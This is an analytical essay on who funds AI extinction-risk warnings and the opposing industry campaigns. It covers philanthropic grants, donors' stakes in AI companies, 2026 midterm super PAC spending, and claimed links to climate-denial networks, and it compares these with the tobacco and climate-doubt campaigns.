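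Projected commitments are also uncertain. In early 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund said it might give away up to $1 billion that year. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. A total based on the fund's plans that summer would have been far too high. Much of the money now promised for AI safety depends on AI companies' share prices, which could also fall.

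The result also depends on what counts as AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites a count that put the foundation's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, about 12% of everything it had given. Weiss-Blatt's figure for the same foundation is six times as large. Part of the difference reflects growth since 2024, but some must come from wider definitions or from money not yet paid. A grant for research on how language models work internally may reduce the risk of extinction without funding any warnings about it. The $15 million for RAND included $10 million for biosecurity, which matters whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous.

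The main finding, that a few donors dominate the field, holds despite these problems. Coefficient Giving agrees with it. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Longterm Wiki's summary of one of the foundation's posts, says that relying on a small number of philanthropists makes the field fragile. Weiss-Blatt goes further and calls the movement "a top down one", but that claim would require evidence that donors tell the groups what to say, which a map of grants can't provide.

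Sacks cites a survey as evidence that the money changed public opinion. In it, 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is weak evidence about the effect of philanthropy. A better test would be whether Americans became more pessimistic after the campaigns began, and whether those who had seen the campaigns changed their minds more than those who hadn't.

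Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, collected replies to Sacks for Fortune. Open Philanthropy said it believed that technology had greatly improved human life, and that its work on AI was meant to manage the risks while realising the benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. This mismatch is evidence against the claim that donors bought American opinion. Adelstein also said that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

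Safety groups interviewed for *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* saw such accusations as an attempt to intimidate them. The accusations may intimidate them, but questions about who funds a political campaign are fair, and the groups ask the same questions about their opponents.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Some donors who fund warnings about AI have also invested in companies that build it. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and is an observer on its board. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects including its rating method. The article concedes that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest it is not simply friendly to the companies, but argues that it should disclose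 such conflicts whatever ratings it gives. That seems reasonable, since a medical journal would expect the same from a researcher whose funder owned shares in the drug's maker.

Moskovitz took part in the same funding round. He told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go "entirely" into philanthropy, and that he had invested for the same safety reasons that guided his donations. If he keeps that promise, he will personally profit little from the company's success, but his foundation will have more to give away if the shares do well.

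The two organisations also had close personal ties in 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-person board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, had once shared a home with Dario Amodei and was married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was for safety work and gave the foundation no shares. He called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation or its grantees. But friendship and marriage can also influence judgement, and a promise to give away profits does not remove that influence.

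In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (Talking Points Memo, October 2026), the site's founder Josh Marshall groups rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists together as the "REL nexus" and observes that they are everywhere, both among the people developing AI and among those sounding the alarm. He finds it bizarre that the industry calls AI essential and inevitable while saying that it may well exterminate everyone within a few years. This is less mysterious given that one community, which expected AI to become immensely powerful, supplied many of the builders and many of their critics.

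Many investors and executives with a stake in AI companies work against extinction warnings rather than paying for them, which suggests that such a stake does not explain why others pay for them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the largest political group opposed to AI regulation. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that the company's board members' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back AI's benefits. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups, funds campaigns against regulation. Some OpenAI researchers, however, donate to candidates who want more regulation.

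A donor's earlier beliefs seem to predict their position better than their shares do, though this is an informal comparison of a handful of famous people. Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, and he probably chose to invest in it partly because its founders shared his fears. Shares may still influence which solutions a donor supports. Someone with a large stake in Anthropic might gladly pay for safety tests, which the company can accept, but be slower to pay for a campaign to ban superintelligence. Sorting grants by what each recipient demands of Anthropic would be a good way to test this.

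The question is becoming more important because employees and founders can now turn shares into donations. TNW points out that the money for AI safety comes from the same few companies whether it arrives as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate grants. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in non-profits and $200 million to a partnership with the Gates Foundation. These projects make more charities dependent on Anthropic, even if they have nothing to do with extinction.

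A safety group whose donors own large amounts of Anthropic stock has a reason to hesitate before asking for a law that would make that stock worthless. It may still do so, as the Center for AI Safety's attack on Anthropic suggests. Financial dependence is a reason to watch how an organisation acts when its donors' interests conflict with its mission, but evidence of this will take some years to collect.

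### The midterm elections

Both sides spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, and official filings make this money easier to trace than most philanthropy. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to most AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman. They found from its Federal Election Commission filings that by mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million and that it and its affiliates had a little over $20 million left.

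Those two sums come to about half of the $100 million. Some of the rest may have gone on staff and other costs, but donors had probably promised a good part of it and not yet paid. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees objected. The caution about counting commitments as spending therefore applies to the industry's money as well as to Weiss-Blatt's map.

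| Group | Position on AI rules | Money raised or promised | Examples of spending by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Opposes most of them | More than $100 million at its launch | $28.4 million in total |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | Supports them | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | $3 million to a group backing Scott Wiener for Congress |
| Guardrails Alliance | Supports them | $11.7 million | $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supports |
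| Tomorrow Together | Supports them | No total announced | $4 million announced |

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported an analysis for Axios that found safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates. That is well above Leading the Future's total, but the comparison is rough. Axios did not say who did the analysis, and some money was counted twice if the figure included both donations to a super PAC and that super PAC's advertisements. Other companies and super PACs also spent against regulation.

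The Democratic primary for a House seat in New York was partly a contest between the two industry camps. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Molly White, who tracks political spending by crypto and AI companies, lists $6,312,121 spent against him by Think Big, a super PAC tied to Leading the Future, and $3,489,768 spent for him by Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's total spending against Bores at $8.2 million. He lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future gained rather little from Bores's defeat.

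Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is the clearest case of a frontier company paying for political campaigns that favour AI regulation. It supports Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture more strongly than a foundation's grants do, because the rules would cover Anthropic itself. But Public First also backed Wiener, whose SB 1047 was at first stricter than Anthropic wanted, and a company that wanted only rules that wouldn't burden it might have chosen a candidate closer to its own position.

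Individual donors gave other reasons. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started donating because of Leading the Future. He feared politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich and ruthless group threatened to punish them, as he thought crypto companies had done in 2024. Leading the Future replied that a law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so people serious about safety should build a broad coalition. It had supported more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, including a sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

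Democrats also complained about some of the safety money. They warned that Guardrails Alliance, which opposed some of their candidates, might help elect Republicans who would regulate AI less. Their complaint was about tactics, but it shows that the groups favouring regulation did not simply serve one party.

### Posts for and against

Online campaigns are harder to trace than election spending because a paid post can look like an ordinary opinion. Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, has paid influencers to spread its message. On the other side, the Frame Fellowship supports people who make videos and other media about AI safety. Such payments don't necessarily change creators' opinions, since an organisation can look for creators who already agree with it. But viewers should know about them, especially when a creator seems to have taken up the subject independently.

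The fullest study of the attacks on risk advocates appeared on 25 September 2026 in Model Republic, a newsletter from The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies and campaigns for stricter oversight. Johnston, who runs the group, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. He identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

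All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, the White House or Innovation Council Action, a group that promotes President Trump's AI policies. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a well-funded influence campaign applied to the accusers as well as their targets.

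The study shows that prominent critics of AI safety often have industry connections, but its method can't establish that they were acting together. Johnston searched for people making these attacks and did not compare them with a random sample of accounts that discuss AI, which might have shown whether industry insiders were unusually hostile or just unusually active. A sudden rise in nine arguments at once could come from a shared plan, but everyone was also reacting to the same resignation.

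Connections don't prove payment, and an investor in AI start-ups may attack regulation without being told to. Johnston acknowledges that commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily, including some on the left who dismiss the warnings as hype. Risk advocates also share donors and use similar wording, so treating these as proof of a conspiracy would implicate them too.

Johnston also has a side in the dispute. The Midas Project refuses direct donations from the companies it monitors and from their leaders, which protects it from one kind of conflict of interest. The rule does not mention the philanthropists who fund AI safety. Readers who distrust Andreessen Horowitz's account of its opponents have reason to apply some of the same caution to Johnston's.

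An earlier article, Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, has better evidence of coordination, though it concerns data centres and not extinction. It examines seven tweets that five conservative accounts posted in February 2026 against a Florida bill to regulate data centres. The tweets appeared within about 27 hours, ending the night before a committee passed the bill by 24 votes to 1. All seven warned of higher taxes or costs, most claimed that the bill would hurt Trump's agenda, and two were nearly identical down to their closing emojis. Authors working independently would be unlikely to write such similar posts. Johnston suspected that a marketing firm had paid for them, but he admitted that he had no "smoking gun" and did not know who the client was.

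Large budgets do not guarantee influence online. Innovation Council Action, led by former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, claimed to have $100 million when it launched in March 2026. Sacks welcomed it as critical to Trump's plans for AI. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* later described a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that hardly anyone watched. Coxon's resignation thread reached far more people without an advertising budget.

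## Ties to people and groups that opposed climate policy

Several people who now campaign for limits on AI once campaigned against climate policy, and a few also disputed climate science. Critics who cite these ties treat the overlap as a clue to where extinction warnings come from. But rich donors and political organisers often have opinions on many subjects, so some overlap would exist even if the two causes were unrelated. Sociologists who study climate denial have faced the same problem, and their work provides a standard for judging the links.

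### How researchers mapped climate denial

A climate-denial network consists of the think tanks, donors, media outlets and campaigners that have disputed climate science. Opposing a carbon tax is not enough to put someone in it. In 2014 the sociologist Robert Brulle published a study of the funding of 91 American organisations that worked against action on climate change, which is a somewhat wider category. He took their income from tax filings for 2003 to 2010 and matched it with grants from 140 foundations. The organisations had a combined income of just over $900 million a year. Brulle could trace an average of $64 million a year (about 7%) to particular foundations, most of them conservative. Many of the organisations also worked on taxes, health care and other subjects, so the $900 million is not a measure of spending on climate denial.

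*Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to 2018. According to CSSN, a research network where Brulle is director of research, annual funding for these organisations rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018, and 74% of the contributions came from sources that the researchers could not identify. Because so much of the money is anonymous, nobody can rule out a donor who secretly funds both climate denial and extinction warnings. But a few publicly named donors supply most of the money for work on AI risk, so a secret donor would probably be a minor backer of that work.

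In *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, Farrell (2015) mapped the ties between 4,556 individuals and 164 organisations that promoted contrarian views on climate. He linked two organisations whenever the same person had ties to both, then calculated how often each organisation lay on the shortest route between two others, a measure called betweenness centrality. Organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations were significantly more central than the rest. Neither the size of the gifts nor an organisation's total wealth made a measurable difference.

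Farrell also compared 40,785 of the organisations' documents with newspaper articles, presidential statements and speeches in Congress, scoring the similarity of their language from 0 to 1. The newspapers' average score was between 0.15 and 0.25. Organisations with Exxon or Koch money scored higher than others, even after Farrell allowed for their type, age and wealth. This is a correlation, and Exxon may have preferred groups that were already well connected and good at getting into the papers. In a companion study, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, he found that corporate money also influenced which themes the groups wrote about.

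In a later study, Farrell searched for the network's members in American philanthropy, using lists of board members, prize winners and people who attended donors' meetings. He found 30 of them in 1997, and their presence had grown by 443% ten years later, according to Physics World's *Machine learning reveals links between climate misinformation and philanthropy*. Someone could run the same search on the donors, boards and conferences of the AI safety movement.

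A comparable case about extinction warnings would need evidence that the same donors fund both these warnings and opposition to climate policy, that staff move between the two causes, or that the two sets of groups plan together. One person who doubts climate science and fears AI is far too little evidence.

### Who makes the claim

The most direct versions of the critique come from opponents of longtermism. Émile Torres set out the connection with climate in a 2021 Current Affairs article, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, an essay on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, goes further and proposes that longtermists now overlap with the "agents of doom", the researcher Luke Kemp's phrase for powerful bodies such as militaries, Big Tech and the fossil fuel industry. Related sources include Adam Becker's interview about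 an "insidious" form of climate denial and two DeSmog reports on AI company staff who spoke at right-wing conferences.

None of these works documents a climate-denial network behind extinction warnings, though some of the links they describe are real. Torres and Becker mainly argue about ideas, and the DeSmog reports cover particular speeches.

### Ranking climate change below AI

In late 2020 Jaan Tallinn told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself until the planet becomes uninhabitable. Torres found the remark perplexing, since climate change will bring famines, lethal heatwaves and mass migration. But Torres also writes that the best science suggests a runaway scenario is unlikely. So although they roughly agree about what the climate will do, they disagree about how much a disaster matters if humanity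 survives it.

Torres blames longtermism for Tallinn's answer and explains the arithmetic. Nick Bostrom has calculated that 10²³ people could exist if humanity colonised the nearby galaxies. A project that helped 0.00000000001% of them would reach 10 billion people, ten times as many as a project that lifted a billion living people out of poverty. By this reasoning, almost any harm that civilisation can recover from looks small. Bostrom once described a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

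In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10, and from climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each. His lower figure for climate change doesn't imply that he denies it, just as his figure for nuclear war doesn't imply that he denies that danger. Someone who thought global warming was a hoax would have no reason to put its risk above zero. Ord's estimates may still be badly wrong, especially the one for AI, which rests largely on his own judgement.

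Torres's better objection is that ranking climate change low can do harm even when the person ranking it accepts the science. Bostrom warned against "frittering away" resources on worthy projects that don't reduce existential risk, and a donor who took this advice would give little to people facing floods in Bangladesh. *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (Torres, 2022) criticized William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* had just become popular. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), which published the essay, told its readers that Torres considered it dangerous to claim that climate change does not threaten human existence. If the claim is mistaken, people who rely on it will do too little about the worst outcomes. Torres's objection is a version of the distraction argument, though, and applies equally to anyone who ranks climate below pandemics or poverty.

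Longtermists have supported climate action and research, which would be unusual for a climate-denial network. MacAskill's book praises clean energy and cites decarbonisation as proof that people can act for the long term. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser with roots in effective altruism, runs a climate fund. Kemp himself worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded, when he led a 2022 paper arguing that scientists had neglected the most catastrophic climate scenarios.

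Coefficient Giving's spending follows this ranking, with far more going to AI than to climate. Effective altruists usually defend such choices by saying that many other donors already fund climate work. Torres adds that the movement once encouraged young people to take well-paid jobs, even at petrochemical companies, and give away part of their salaries. This is a fair criticism of a charity movement, but it does not connect the movement's fear of AI with doubts about climate change.

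### Thiel and Musk

Peter Thiel comes closest to a shared donor. He invested in DeepMind, gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and gave the keynote at the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit. In 2014 he said that people spent "way too much time thinking about climate change" and far too little thinking about AI. He also funded *Inference*, a science magazine that published creationism and attacks on climate science. Becker told Takver in the interview that discovering who funded the magazine led him to write his book.

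Of the donors, Thiel comes closest to linking AI-risk advocacy with climate denial. If Farrell's map had included AI groups, it would show Thiel connecting MIRI to a publication that disputed climate science. But his gifts to MIRI ended well before the 2023 statement, and he has since turned against the people he used to fund. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he suggested that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

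Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Torres cites a 2021 interview in which Musk said that present levels of carbon dioxide did not much concern him, but that continued acceleration might bring sudden, "non-linear" change. That view is close to Tallinn's and hard to reconcile with climate denial. Musk had made much of his fortune from electric cars, and he resigned from two of President Trump's advisory councils in protest when Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

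Musk later spent more than $250 million helping to re-elect Trump, and Becker criticises him for powering an xAI data centre in Tennessee with gas turbines that lacked permits. A critic can reasonably say that he has abandoned the climate cause. But Musk was warning about AI by 2014, years before his politics changed, so that change cannot explain the warnings.

### Waiting for AI to fix the climate

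Becker distinguishes outright denial, as in Thiel's magazine, from the belief that people can deal with the climate later, once they have built a god-like AI or moved into space. As an example of this belief, he cites Sam Altman, who said in 2023 that climate change would not be very hard for a superintelligence to solve. He also cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and should focus on building AI that can solve the problem. Becker thinks such promises let companies burn as much fossil fuel as they like in the meantime.

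Altman has made promises as well as warned of extinction, so the argument applies to some of the people who give such warnings. It also applies to Tallinn, who said in 2021 that superintelligence might threaten human existence within 10 to 50 years, but that all other risks would become "much more manageable" if people got AI right. A person can easily hold both the fear of extinction and the hope of rescue, since both assume that AI will become enormously powerful.

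Someone who expects AI to solve climate change has a reason to build data centres quickly and worry about emissions later, while someone who expects it to kill everyone has a reason to slow down, which would probably also mean fewer gas turbines. Becker's criticism is most convincing against people who use the hope of a climate solution to excuse emissions, and they need not believe that AI is dangerous at all. Calling this attitude denial stretches the word, since Altman and Schmidt accept that the planet is warming.

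### Conservatives recruited to the cause

The links to conservative campaigners are more recent. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), donors who feared AI funded work aimed at elite institutions for about a decade. A surge of public anger at AI companies then encouraged risk advocates to look for allies elsewhere. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute said that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

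Humans First is the best-documented case. Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's programme *War Room*, met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety in 2025, and they discussed starting a popular movement. Zhang and a colleague incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the Center lent it money. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that people at the Center asked around for someone to lead the new group's conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested Amy Kremer. She had organised some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

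The group's left-wing half included Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a youth campaign for action on climate change. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes a meeting he helped organise in a New York church hall in March, at which Allen represented the right. A month later the two halves separated, and Humans First became a purely conservative organisation chaired by Kremer, who said that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways".

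The Center for AI Safety was looking for people who could organise a crowd, and it recruited them from both sides of the climate dispute. If a climate-denial network had wanted to spread fear of AI, the conservatives would have recruited the researchers. Humans First depends on the Center to some extent, since it had not repaid the Center's loan by the summer, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was. Critics on the right have used this to call the group a front for effective altruists. There is more evidence for that accusation than for the idea that Kremer is a front for oil companies.

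Kremer and Allen don't put extinction at the centre of their case either. Kremer says she took up the issue because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped people to kill themselves. Allen, who left after the split, has never believed that AI will lead to collective ruin, but he found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. In July the group joined a protest against a data centre in New Jersey, a cause that many climate campaigners would support.

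### What the recruits did about climate

Bannon has the clearest record of opposing climate action. He ran Breitbart, a news site that regularly disputed climate science, and as Trump's chief strategist in 2017 he pushed for withdrawal from the Paris agreement, the decision that led Musk to resign. Glenn Beck presented a 2007 television special, *Exposed: The Climate of Fear*, and mocked Al Gore's film with a bestseller, *An Inconvenient Book*. Both men belong in the climate-denial network on any reasonable definition. They signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, more than two years after the Center for AI Safety's statement.

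Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, lead Public First, which Anthropic helps fund. In 2013, as the new chairman of a House subcommittee on the environment, Stewart said he was less convinced than many people that man-made climate change was a serious threat. But Public First also backed Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law requiring large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, which a climate-denial network would be unlikely to do.

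Steinhauser used to run campaigns for FreedomWorks, a conservative group that fought the 2009 cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. FreedomWorks grew out of an organisation that the Koch brothers had founded. He comes closest to being a staff member who moved from one cause to the other. But he left FreedomWorks more than a decade ago, and it closed in 2024, before the Alliance for Secure AI opened, so the two organisations could not have coordinated. Kremer's link is weaker because, although Tea Party groups generally opposed the bill, she became famous for other causes.

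Before Humans First, Kremer chaired the group behind the Tea Party Express bus tours and created Great America PAC, Women for Trump and Women for America First. By Farrell's method, she alone would produce ten lines on a network map of these five organisations, four of them leading to Humans First. Farrell's own map is informative because it contains thousands of people, whereas a map with only a handful of recruits would mostly show their earlier careers.

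A group that recruits conservative organisers in the United States is also likely to recruit some who opposed climate policy. Suppose 70% of these organisers have done so. If an AI group picks five at random, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one has opposed climate policy and a 17% chance that all five have. If the true share is 90%, the chance that all five have rises to 59%. The records of Bannon, Beck, Stewart, Steinhauser and Kremer are therefore about what one would expect from a campaign that wanted conservative support. The Republicans backed by the industry's super PACs probably include people with similar histories.

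*Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of groups in many countries, argues that economic self-interest no longer fully explains opposition to climate action, which has become part of a wider culture war with populist and anti-science strands. This suggests another reason for the overlap, since a populist who distrusts climate scientists because they seem to speak for a remote elite may distrust AI executives for the same reason. Bannon's two positions are then consistent, even though he got neither of them from an oil company or an AI laboratory.

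### Two conferences

DeSmog has reported on contacts between AI company staff and gatherings hostile to climate policy. In June 2026 Chloe Lubinski, who handles Anthropic's research partnerships with faith and philosophy traditions, spoke at the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship (ARC) conference in London. *Anthropic Crowdsourced Ethics Feedback at a Far-Right London Confab* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that ARC's funders include oil and gas investors and Trump donors. Lubinski told the audience that AI laboratories needed informed critics and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

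That is a request for moral advice, not an extinction warning. Lubinski was also repeating a message that Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah had delivered at the Vatican in May, and the Catholic Church has called for action on climate change for years. The company seems to be courting many kinds of religious audiences. Santarsiero fairly asks why it would look for moral oversight at a conference with such funders, but the answer has little to do with whether Anthropic believes its own warnings.

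The second speech counts against the critique. Adam Goucher, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, spoke in July at the London offshoot of the Conservative Political Action Conference (CPAC). *OpenAI Draws Fire for Employee's Remarks at Pro-Trump CPAC GB Event* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the organisers renamed his panel from "How AI Can Deliver the British Counter-Revolution" to "The Right to Compute". Goucher, who said he was speaking in a personal capacity, complained about obstacles to building data centres in Britain, including OpenAI's own paused project. He also appeared to agree with a suggestion that the Chinese government was funding opposition to data centres.

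Goucher was arguing for deregulation, which people who fear extinction mostly don't want. The campaigner Nick Dearden told Barnett that the event showed a "deep connection" between technology monopolies and the radical right. If so, the connection is a shared wish to build data centres quickly, and extinction warnings make that harder.

### Climate sceptics who attack the warnings

The climate-denial blog Watts Up With That?, which calls itself the world's most viewed site on climate change, published at least four posts hostile to AI-extinction warnings in the seven weeks from 6 September 2026. If climate deniers were behind the warnings, their own publications would presumably promote them. *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (Worrall, 2026) repeated the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's account of being offered payment to alarm her viewers. Five days later, Worrall's *Why the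 AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* argued that breaking into a weak computer system "does not equal global doomsday".

The guest post *Pumpkin Spice and the AI Apocalypse* (2026) on Watts Up With That? compared warnings from Anthropic researchers to the seasonal rituals of an American autumn. It appeared five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The fourth post, the October attack on effective altruism, blamed a charity movement instead of a single researcher. Four posts arguing in the same direction suggest that the website has a settled view, though it can publish guests it disagrees with.

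The Heartland Institute is a think tank that Brulle and colleagues call "a central organization". ExxonMobil, the Koch family's foundations and the American Petroleum Institute have funded it in the past. DeSmog's *Climate Denier Group Pushes States to Embrace Coal Power for Data Centers* describes a presentation that Heartland's president, James Taylor, gave to state legislators in July 2025. Taylor told them that "the climate crisis simply does not exist" and that they should keep coal plants open to meet the growing demand from data centres. Heartland therefore has a practical reason to welcome AI, since a pause in its development would remove one of Taylor's arguments for coal.

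Taylor spoke at a side event of the annual meeting of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together companies and state lawmakers to write model bills. ALEC's advisory council of private firms includes the Koch companies' lobbying arm and a trade association that represents Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and Facebook had left ALEC in 2014. That year Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, accused the group of lying about climate change.

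These seats are formal ties of the kind Farrell counted, and they are stronger than any tie between climate denial and extinction warnings. They concern energy and state legislation. Most of the companies on that list have leaders who play down the danger of extinction. The ties support Becker's complaint about technology companies and fossil fuels, but they are not evidence that either side was involved in the warnings.

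Some opponents of AI-extinction warnings also have links to climate scepticism. Jordan Schachtel publishes Dossier, which dismisses fear of climate change and fear of AI as the same trick. He is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, the group that promotes President Trump's AI policies. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 lists "existential risk" and "sustainability" among the enemy ideas it blames for demoralising society. The standard that treats Kremer as evidence of a conspiracy is so loose that it would also make Schachtel evidence of one on the other side.

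Dossier also notes that Bill McKibben, probably the best-known climate campaigner in the United States, signed the 2023 extinction statement, which is awkward for the critique. He said that people had failed to heed early warnings about the climate and that with AI it would be smart to "actually think this one through". Like Bannon, he is one person, and his signature doesn't show that environmentalists are behind the warnings either. But he signed at the beginning, before Bannon became involved.

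The table rates each link by how well it supports the claim that opponents of climate action are behind extinction warnings.

| Link | Source | Support for the critique | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn says climate change is probably not an existential risk | Current Affairs | Weak | He ranks climate below AI but does not dispute the science |
| Thiel funded both MIRI and a magazine that attacked climate science | Takver for the magazine | Moderate, but out of date | One donor paid for both, then turned against risk advocates |
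| Musk funded the Future of Life Institute and later backed Trump | Current Affairs for the gift | Weak | His AI warnings began before his politics changed |
| Technology leaders expect AI to fix the climate | Takver | Weak | Some people hold this hope and also fear extinction |
| Bannon and Beck campaign against superintelligence | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Weak | Two climate sceptics joined an existing cause |
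| Steinhauser worked for FreedomWorks | His earlier career | Weak to moderate | One organiser changed causes, with a gap of years |
| Kremer chairs Humans First | Transformer | Weak | Risk advocates recruited a Tea Party organiser in 2026 |
| Stewart co-leads Public First | His remarks in 2013 | Weak | A climate sceptic shares control with a Democrat |
| An Anthropic employee spoke at ARC | Santarsiero | Very weak | The company sought moral advice from a group with oil and gas funders |
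| An OpenAI employee spoke at CPAC Great Britain | Barnett | None | He argued for data centres and deregulation |
| OpenAI's trade association and a Koch company advise ALEC | DeSmog | None | The industries share a lobbying forum on other subjects |
| A leading climate-sceptic site mocks extinction warnings | Watts Up With That? | Counts against it | Prominent climate sceptics reject the warnings |
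| Heartland promotes coal for data centres | DeSmog | Counts against it | A central climate-denial group gains from faster AI growth |

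## Comparisons with the tobacco and climate-denial campaigns

Critics draw on the history of the tobacco and climate disputes to make different comparisons. Some liken AI companies to cigarette makers, and others liken people who dismiss extinction warnings to climate deniers. Conservative columnists liken the warnings themselves to climate alarm. Even where two campaigns use the same methods, they may not share donors or staff.

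### What the cigarette companies did

In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that research on the dangers of smoking would lead to regulation. Weeks later they ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protected public health. They also set up a fund for independent research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the fund worked. By 1986 it claimed to have given scientists more than $130 million, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, such as whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused any proposal that admitted smoking was dangerous.

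Internal papers that came out in lawsuits in the 1990s showed that tobacco companies had privately accepted the evidence against cigarettes. One executive had written that doubt was "our product."

In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway followed this method through later disputes, including those over acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. In each case, opponents of regulation tried to "keep the controversy alive" long after scientists had agreed. A few physicists took part in several of these disputes, notably Fred Seitz and Fred Singer, who worked with conservative think tanks and private companies. Oreskes and Conway describe them as fierce anti-communists who sincerely saw regulation as a step towards socialism but still misled the public about the science.

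The sociologist Reiner Grundmann accepted that the book was well researched but criticised it for assuming that policy would follow once people understood the science. His objection also applies to AI, since people who agree about the danger favour policies ranging from outside audits to a worldwide ban.

### Selling danger instead of doubt

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an essay for AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives talk about a future harm, whereas cigarette makers asked for more evidence of a present one. In his account, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the executives seem the only people able to control what they have built. He says social media companies still use the tobacco industry's method. In a March 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube said the evidence that the companies'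 products cause addiction was too weak.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

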